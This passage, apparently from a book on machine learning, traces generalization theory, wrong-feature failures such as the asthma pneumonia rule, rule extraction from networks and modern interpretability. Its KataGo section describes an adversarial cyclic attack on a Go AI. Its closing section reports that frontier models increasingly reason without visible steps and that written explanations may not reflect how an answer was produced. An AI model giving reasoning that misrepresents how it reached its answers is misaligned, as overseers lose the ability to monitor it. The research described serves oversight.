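A network's *training error* is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong, and its *test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples that the researchers kept out of training. LeCun's first network for postal digits had a training error of 0.14 percent and a test error of 5 percent. A post office mainly needs to know the test error, because the mail it handles will be new to the network. A program that only stored all 7,291 training images with their labels would have a training error of zero but could not read any new mail.

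A network *overfits* if it learns accidental features of its training examples. If three of the 4s in a small collection happened to have ink blots, a network might learn that a blot means 4, and then misread a blotted 9 in the test set. Long training can make this worse, so researchers often set some examples aside and stop training when the network's error on them stops falling.

### How many examples are enough

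*What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989) works out how many training examples would rule out serious overfitting. The number depends on the network's flexibility, measured by its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. This is the largest number of points that a type of model can divide into two groups in every possible way.

A threshold unit with two inputs divides points with a straight line. Three points in a triangle can be labeled yes or no in eight ways, and a different line can produce each labeling. Four points can be labeled in 16 ways, and however the points are arranged, at least one labeling can't be produced by any line. For example, no line can produce exclusive-or on the corners of a square. The unit's VC dimension is therefore 3.

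Flexibility matters because a model that can fit any labels on 50 examples would have fitted random labels just as well, so its success on those 50 is no evidence that it has learned anything. If the same model fits 50,000 examples, luck is a poor explanation. Baum and Haussler proved that a network of *N* threshold units with *W* weights has a VC dimension of at most 2*W* log₂(*eN*), so it grows only a little faster than the number of weights. From this they derived a guarantee. Choose an acceptable error rate *ε*, and collect at least

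*m* = (32*W*/*ε*) ln(32*N*/*ε*)

random examples. If training finds weights that get all but a fraction *ε*/2 of these right, the network will almost certainly get all but a fraction *ε* of future cases right. The chance that this fails is at most 8*e*^(−1.5*W*), which for nine weights is about 1 in 90,000.

The table applies the formula to the nine-weight staircase network and to two real networks discussed below, with an acceptable error of 10 percent.

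| Network | Weights | Examples by the formula | Examples by the rule of thumb | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staircase light | 9 | 20,000 | 90 | 4 |
| pneumonia risk | about 600 | 1.5 million | 6,000 | 9,847 |
| ALVINN, a driving network | about 5,000 | 15 million | 50,000 | about 750 |

The formula gives a figure of 20,000 examples for a light that has only four possible cases. Baum and Haussler knew that the constant 32 was too high. Without the constants and the logarithm, the formula reduces to *W*/*ε*, or ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy. Widrow had already recommended this rule of thumb, and it seemed to work fairly well in practice. The last two rows are rough because the theorem covers threshold units with a single yes-or-no output. Baum and Haussler only conjectured that something similar holds for the smooth units that backpropagation needs.

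They also proved that for some problems no training procedure can reliably succeed with far fewer than *W*/*ε* examples. Following roads and reading handwriting are evidently easier than those problems. LeCun's digit network had almost 10,000 weights, so by the rule of thumb it needed about 200,000 examples to reach its 5 percent error, 27 times as many as it had. The theory of 1989 gave grounds for trusting a network trained on plenty of data, but it could not explain why networks did well with so little. By the late 1990s theorists had a partial explanation, that the size of the weights can matter more than their number.

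### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a formula that predicted the error rate exactly would not predict which cases a network would get wrong. The digit network misread about 100 of 2,007 test digits, and the theory could not have identified which ones. An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate within a group. A medical network that is wrong about 1 percent of patients may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up one patient in 200.

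The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, as if the training set had been picked at random from all the cases. An error rate measured on test examples from the same collection as the training set has the same limitation. Most of the well-known failures of trained systems happened because the cases they were used on were no longer like the training examples.

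### A network that learned to drive

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University describes ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. It had five hidden units and 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

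Pomerleau first trained his driving network on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. When the drawn roads were straighter than the test road, the network had trouble with sharp curves. He then trained it on real roads while a person drove, and he foresaw two problems. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of how to recover from drifting to the side. And a long straight stretch would make it forget what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead.

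For the first problem, Pomerleau used a computer to shift each camera image sideways, making 14 more in which the van seemed off center, and corrected the steering direction for each. For the second, he kept a varied set of 200 images and replaced only 15 at a time, mostly those the network already handled best. After about five minutes of training, ALVINN could drive along parts of the road it had not been trained on.

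Pomerleau foresaw these failures by asking what the examples left out, without looking at the network's weights. This gave him some of the foresight that a programmer gets from reading rules, but less control over which features the network would use. On roads with several lanes, the hidden units came to detect the painted lines, while on single-lane roads they responded to the road's edges or to any road-shaped area of similar brightness. Lecture slides by Interactive Systems Labs show a case in which the road varied in width and the hidden units tracked just one edge. That is a sensible way to steer on such a road, but nobody had programmed it, and it would presumably fail wherever that edge was hard to see. Pomerleau does not report a failure of this kind, so ALVINN is better evidence that networks learn features nobody specified than that this is dangerous.

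### The tank detector

The most famous example of a network learning the wrong feature probably never happened. In the usual story, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on photographs that the researchers had kept back from training, but no better than chance on a new set. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

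*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay, collects many versions of this story and finds no first-hand source for any. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had picked up differences in weather, time of day or film development. The earliest printed version in the collection is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the critics of expert systems. They called it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he told the story in a book the same year. Minsky also told the story.

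The story may have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963, but Kanal remembered the project as a success that the Army thought good enough to classify. An earlier report from the same research describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness.

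Similar mistakes do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 kinds of insects in alcohol, one kind at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The trained system seemed surprisingly accurate, but it was using the bubbles to tell the kinds apart and ignoring the insects. Testing it on photographs held back from training could not have exposed the problem, because those had the same bubbles.

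### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they compared eight models built from the records of patients at 78 American hospitals. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352. About 11 percent of the patients had died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been wrong about 11 percent of the time, and a 10 percent error rate of the kind in the table above would have been of very little use.

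One model was a neural network with eight hidden units. Another came from a program that learned readable rules, such as one that predicted death if the patient's systolic blood pressure was 60 or lower. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

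Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original study, recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took the rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so good that fewer of them died. If a model had used this pattern to decide who could stay at home, asthmatics would have missed the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

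The researchers could know that something like this might happen without seeing the rule. All their patients had been in the hospital, and Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had listed the same assumption as a limitation in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The assumption is false for asthma. Testing could not reveal this, because hospitals had treated the test patients the same way as the training patients. The ideal remedy would have been to send patients home at random, which Cooper and colleagues ruled out as unethical.

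The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. Caruana and colleagues stress that they could have repaired it for asthma, for example by removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about other patterns they did not know of. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The team preferred logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change its sign.

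Neither of the two papers from the 1990s mentions the asthma rule, so the account of its discovery depends on what Caruana and his coauthors wrote twenty years later. But they trained a new, readable model on the same 14,199 patients and found the same pattern, which is good evidence that it was in the data. The new model also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with lower risk, possibly for the same reason. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that such a model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under existing care, and needs repair only when doctors use it to choose the care.

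It is less clear how much accuracy the team gave up. Caruana and colleagues measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the network's lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure on those patients and found all eight models within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from any of the others would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases.

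The study is unusually useful for the common argument because the rule-based models and the network were of similar size. The rule-based models had 475 conditions on average, and the network had about 600 weights. People could read the rules one by one but could not read the weights that way. Size does not explain this difference, and neither does authorship, because a program had learned the rules too. Even so, reading one rule did not tell a doctor what the model would predict, because when rules conflicted over a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side.

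### Opponents who choose the cases

In Go, an opponent can deliberately search for a network's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a network solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that is much stronger than any human player. Their network learned a *cyclic attack*, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones. The attack could succeed even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to use it without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

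KataGo's ordinary results did not reveal this, because ordinary opponents hardly ever play this way. Baum and Haussler's guarantee does not apply here either, because it covers cases drawn at random and an attacker picks the worst ones.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers retrained the attacking network against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65 percent of games in which KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. After the developers added positions from these new attacks, the researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. The original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program, so the extra training helped somewhat. But KataGo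 had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle, which a person can grasp from one diagram.

### Hand-written programs and unforeseen cases

Hand-written programs also fail on cases that nobody planned for, as MYCIN would have with cholera and Deep Thought did with its wall of pawns. Testers judged MYCIN and XCON on sample cases, much as they would have judged a network, because they could not tell from the rules how good the results would be. The rules were useful for narrower questions, such as whether MYCIN could handle cholera, because a reader could have searched them for anything about replacing lost fluid.

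In perception, hand-written rules often worked less well than learning from examples. A programmer who wanted a computer to follow a road had to decide which features mattered, write a detector for each, and work out how to steer by them. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns did this for features such as painted lines, and his system drove at up to 60 miles per hour on the autobahn, but Pomerleau notes that it was limited to highways. Pomerleau's ALVINN networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They reached 20 miles per hour, which was the van's top speed and more than twice the speed of any other system that steered the same van by its sensors. Pomerleau did not compare how often the systems failed, so the results show that ALVINN was more versatile, but not that it was safer.

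Anyone who knew that Dickmanns's system followed painted lines could predict that it would have trouble on a dirt road. To make the same prediction about ALVINN, a person had to know which roads Pomerleau had trained it on.

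## Drawing a readable account out of a trained network

The pneumonia team discovered the asthma rule because one of its models consisted of rules that doctors could read. From the late 1980s, other researchers tried to derive such rules from trained neural networks. This work, which they called *rule extraction*, was the first organized attempt to keep the accuracy of networks while regaining the readability of expert systems.

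One early network, by Stephen Gallant, diagnosed illnesses and printed explanations a little like MYCIN's. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes how the program produced them. To explain why a unit was on, it built a rule from the inputs that had helped turn the unit on, adding the heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeded that of all the inputs left out. If four inputs have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, the rule needs only the first two, because the others can subtract at most 3 from their total of 8. Doctors judged the rules reasonable. But each rule covered only one unit in one case, and Gallant saw the method as a way to help people who build expert systems, not to replace them.

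### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Researchers who wanted rules for a whole network judged a set of rules by three criteria. *Accuracy* is how often the rules give the right answer. *Fidelity* is how often they give the same answer as the network. *Comprehensibility* is how easily a person can understand them, which researchers usually estimate by counting the rules and their conditions.

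These three do not always go together. Suppose a network checks 100 eggs for cracks and gets 90 right, and three people each extract a set of rules from it.

| Extracted rules | Agree with the network where it is right (90 eggs) | Agree where it is wrong (10 eggs) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rules | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 rules | 85 | 10 | 95% | 85% |
| 3,000 rules | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

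An egg is either cracked or sound, so when the network is wrong about an egg, rules that disagree with it are right. The five rules are the easiest to read and the best at checking eggs, so a farm could use them instead of the network. But they don't explain why the network passed a cracked egg, because they reject every such egg. The 3,000 rules describe the network perfectly, but there are so many that nobody will read them.

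The standard way to classify extraction methods comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). As El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, summarize it, it has five dimensions:

- the form of the rules, such as plain if-then rules or rules with vague terms like "high"
- *translucency*, or how far the method looks inside the network: *decompositional* methods write rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them, *pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and *eclectic* methods do some of both
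- portability, or whether the method works on any network or only on specially built or trained ones
- the quality of the rules, which includes the three measures above and also consistency, meaning whether the rules give the same answers if someone trains the network again
- how much computation the method needs

### "M of N" rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin developed a decompositional method that made the problem easier by starting with rules. They turned textbook rules about DNA into a network in which nearly every unit stood for a term in the rules, corrected the network by training it on examples, and then turned it back into rules.

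The obvious way to do the last step is to look for every set of inputs whose weights add up to enough to turn a unit on. A unit with seven inputs has 128 sets to check, but one with 60 inputs has more than a billion billion. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules they found this way were really counts, such as "at least three of these four". In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, they show how to look for the counts directly. Their example is a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9.

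1. Group the inputs with similar weights. A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop any group that cannot affect the outcome. The four light inputs add up to at most 4.4. With one heavy input the sum is then 10.5, which is still too low, while two heavy inputs reach 12.2 without any help. The light inputs never matter.
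4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights fixed, to repair any damage from the earlier steps. This example needs no repair.
5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is on if 6.1 times the number of heavy inputs that are on exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule: Z is on if at least 2 of A, C and F are on.

Rules of this kind are called "M of N" rules. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on *promoters*, short stretches of DNA that start the process of using a gene. The textbook rules required a perfect match and rejected all 53 real promoters in the test collection. After training, the network had about 3,000 connections. Searching for sets of inputs produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The M of N method produced fewer rules than the textbook had, and they were about as accurate as the network.

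Biologists could learn something from these rules, which accepted partial matches and left out the textbook's conditions about the twist of the DNA. A program that revised the rules directly, without a network, dropped the same conditions, so the omission is probably due to the data rather than the extraction method.

Towell and Shavlik still called the rules "somewhat murky". One rule adds 4.0 points for each letter of DNA that matches a certain pattern, 1.5 for each match with a second pattern and 0.5 for each match with a third, subtracts 1.5 for each match with a fourth, and requires a total above 10. This is a weighted sum of named parts, as in Samuel's checkers program. The method assumes that training does not change what the units stand for and that every unit is almost fully on or off. A network that starts from random weights, as NETtalk did, does not meet the first assumption because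 its units do not stand for anything before training.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also report fidelity on a second DNA task. The rules gave the same answer as the network on 93 percent of the training examples. They matched it on 95 percent of the examples it got right, but on only 31 percent of those it got wrong. Anyone who used the rules to explain one of the network's mistakes would therefore usually have been explaining an answer the network had not given.

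### Validity intervals

Sebastian Thrun wanted rules that were certain to match the network, even if its individual units didn't represent nameable concepts. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, he proves each rule by contradiction.

Suppose a unit has three inputs between 0 and 1 and answers yes if

2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₃ − 2 is greater than 0.

The proposed rule is that the answer is yes whenever *x*₁ is at least 0.8 and *x*₂ is at least 0.6. An input in these ranges would break the rule if its sum were 0 or less, but the lowest possible sum is 1.6 + 1.8 − 1 − 2 = 0.4. The rule therefore holds for every input in these ranges, whatever the value of *x*₃, including infinitely many that nobody has tried. If the rule allowed *x*₂ to be as low as 0.4, the lowest sum would be −0.2 and the rule would be false.

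For a network with hidden units, Thrun's program gives every unit a range of possible values, its *validity interval*. It works forwards from the inputs to find which values the hidden units can take, and backwards from the supposed wrong answer to find which values they would need. Each pass narrows the ranges. If a unit has no values left, the wrong answer cannot occur and the program has proved the rule. To find rules worth proving, it starts from one example and widens the ranges around it as long as the proof works.

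Thrun tried this on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, whatever the angles of the other three. That rule covered 17 percent of all possible positions, and most others covered far less.

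| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The general rules covered positions well away from the table. Near the table, the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and rules made of separate ranges can only fill a curved region with smaller and smaller boxes. This mismatch explains why 10,000 rules were not enough, even though the network had just five hidden units. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn every network into a short and accurate set of rules.

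### TREPAN: questioning the network

Mark Craven and Shavlik took the pedagogical approach. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes their program TREPAN, which feeds cases to the network and records the outputs. From these, without using the network's weights, it builds a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification.

Programs that grow trees directly from data run short of examples. With 303 patients, four yes-or-no questions in a row leave an average of 19 patients per branch, too few to choose a good fifth question. TREPAN can generate more patients and run them through the network. It draws each feature's value at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data, but every generated patient must fit the answers already given on that branch. It uses at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, to choose each question.

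TREPAN always extends the tree where it can gain the most fidelity. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40 percent of cases reach, with 10 percent disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that 10 percent reach, with 50 percent disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. It finds the question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which can produce M-of-N questions. A branch ends when the network gives nearly all of its cases the same answer. The tree stops growing at 15 questions.

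Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognizing promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognizing the parts of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples), and classifying 435 members of Congress by their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree (TREPAN / C4.5) |
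|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference from C4.5 on the promoter task was not statistically significant. A doctor who wanted a readable tree would have gotten a more accurate one by training a network and extracting the tree from it.

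TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can contain several conditions. Its promoter tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility only by the size of the trees, and did not test whether doctors or biologists could use them.

The promoter figures also show the problem that Towell and Shavlik had found. The tree disagreed with the network on 14.3 percent of the test sequences. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracy figures imply that these disagreements consisted of about 8.6 percent of all test sequences where the network was right and about 5.7 percent where the tree was right. The network was wrong on about 9.4 percent of all test sequences, so the tree gave the opposite answer for roughly 60 percent of the network's mistakes.

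### Why the rules ran out

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988 and found many more from the 1990s, then a decline. Most of the 89 papers they reviewed describe methods suited to networks with few layers. Decompositional methods produce at least one rule per unit, and small errors in the rules for one layer carry over into the next.

Pedagogical methods avoid this problem, but they need inputs that mean something individually. A heart patient is described by 13 named features, such as age. An image of a handwritten digit has hundreds of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 137 is easy to read but explains nothing. TREPAN's way of inventing cases also fails for images, because choosing each pixel independently produces static, and how a network classifies static reveals little about how it recognizes a 7. Language models are difficult too, because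 they choose each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and a decision tree with 15 yes-or-no questions can give at most 16 different answers.

### Finding features in mixed activations

Researchers who study large networks therefore returned to the hidden units, which had been hard to interpret even in NETtalk. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most famous difficult unit, in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that has more things to represent than it has units represents them as overlapping patterns.

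The usual tool for separating such patterns is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations (the outputs of its units) from a long list of candidate features, using only a few features at a time. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder first gives each feature a strength,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are weights that it learns. It then rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' patterns *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt activations and the real ones, plus a penalty on the total strength.

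The penalty matters because there is usually more than one way to rebuild the same activations. Suppose two units represent three things.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat's face | 2 | 1 |
| front of a car | 2 | −1 |
| dog's face | −1 | 2 |

If the units' values are 2 and 1, the picture could show a cat. It could also show a car and a dog, because the car's pattern at strength 1.67 and the dog's at 1.33 add up to the same values. The cat has a total strength of 1 and the mixture has a total of 3, so the penalty favors the cat. This relies on the assumption that only a few things are usually present at once. The autoencoder doesn't supply the word "cat", so a person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate the feature and name it.

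### Tracing features to an answer

A list of features shows what a network represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Researchers use *circuit tracing* to study the steps in between. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) applies it to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The method replaces each part of the model with a *transcoder*, a variant of the autoencoder that learns to predict the part's output from its input using sparse features. In the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on, only about 10 to 20 features are active for each word.

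Suppose a model has to complete "The currency of the country where Mozart was born is the". The trace might begin with a feature for Mozart, which activates one for Austria. The Austria feature and a feature for currency then together activate one for the euro. To measure a link, the researcher multiplies the strength of the earlier feature by the weight that connects it to the later one. If the Austria feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to the euro feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The researcher then drops the small contributions and tests the remaining links on the original model. Replacing the Austria feature with the one for Japan should change the answer to "yen". If it does not, the trace is wrong, even if it looks plausible.

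This test matters because the transcoders only approximate the model, so the question of fidelity arises again. A trace also covers only one prompt, whereas TREPAN's tree was meant to cover every case.

### How well do the descriptions work?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, provide one of the few recent sets of numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with published weights, and examined its own hidden units, which they call neurons, instead of using an autoencoder.

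The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at every step. This raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on a small minority of neurons at each step. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main role involved Colorado, and a rare second role involved tornadoes.

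To test the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues gave them to another model that could not see the neurons, and it distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, and even a description as vague as "American places" would do well. In a harder test, they removed the neuron, which made the language model worse, and then put back activity that the judging model had guessed word by word from the description. For strong activations, this restored 73 percent of the performance they considered recoverable.

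Both figures measure fidelity for one neuron at a time. They do not measure the share of the model's answers that anyone can explain, because those answers depend on many neurons at once and on weak activations that the descriptions leave out.

Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known image network. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. If this is right, design alone can make a trained network much easier or harder to read. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and The Information covered the work under the title *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

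### Less ambitious aims

Two of the main research groups have stopped treating a complete account as their chief goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. By December 2026 it was focusing on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as explaining why a model misbehaved and detecting problems that do not show in its output.

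Newer tools give partial readings of a model's state. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary sentences. These sentences are far easier to read than a list of features, but they can be fluent and still misdescribe an activation, just as a neat rule can misdescribe a network. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still called them a valuable tool in June.

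### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*. Anyone can read it without special tools, and it looks like a return to the kind of explanation MYCIN gave.

The text can help produce the answer rather than only explain it afterwards, because the model reads what it has written so far each time it chooses another word. Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 286. It writes down 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and adds them up to 99,242. Someone could change the second number to 28,760 and let the model continue. If it now answers 100,242, it was using the written steps to produce the answer. If it still answers 99,242, it either detected the change or had worked out the product inside the network without needing the written steps.

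Written reasoning is therefore the best guide to how a model solves problems that it cannot solve without it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As that ability grows, readers have less reason to assume that the steps they see are the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey cites this concern as a reason to inspect activations directly.

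Whether a language model's explanations improve on MYCIN's depends on what the user wants to know. MYCIN could show the rule that had led it to withhold tetracycline from a child, but not the reason for the rule. A language model can easily add that the drug blackens growing teeth, but nothing about the way the model works guarantees that this fact led to the advice. The model may have followed a pattern in the prescriptions it was trained on and added the reason because doctors usually give one. A medical student can learn from the explanation either way, but a hospital that wants to predict the model's advice for the next child needs to know whether the stated reason produced the advice.
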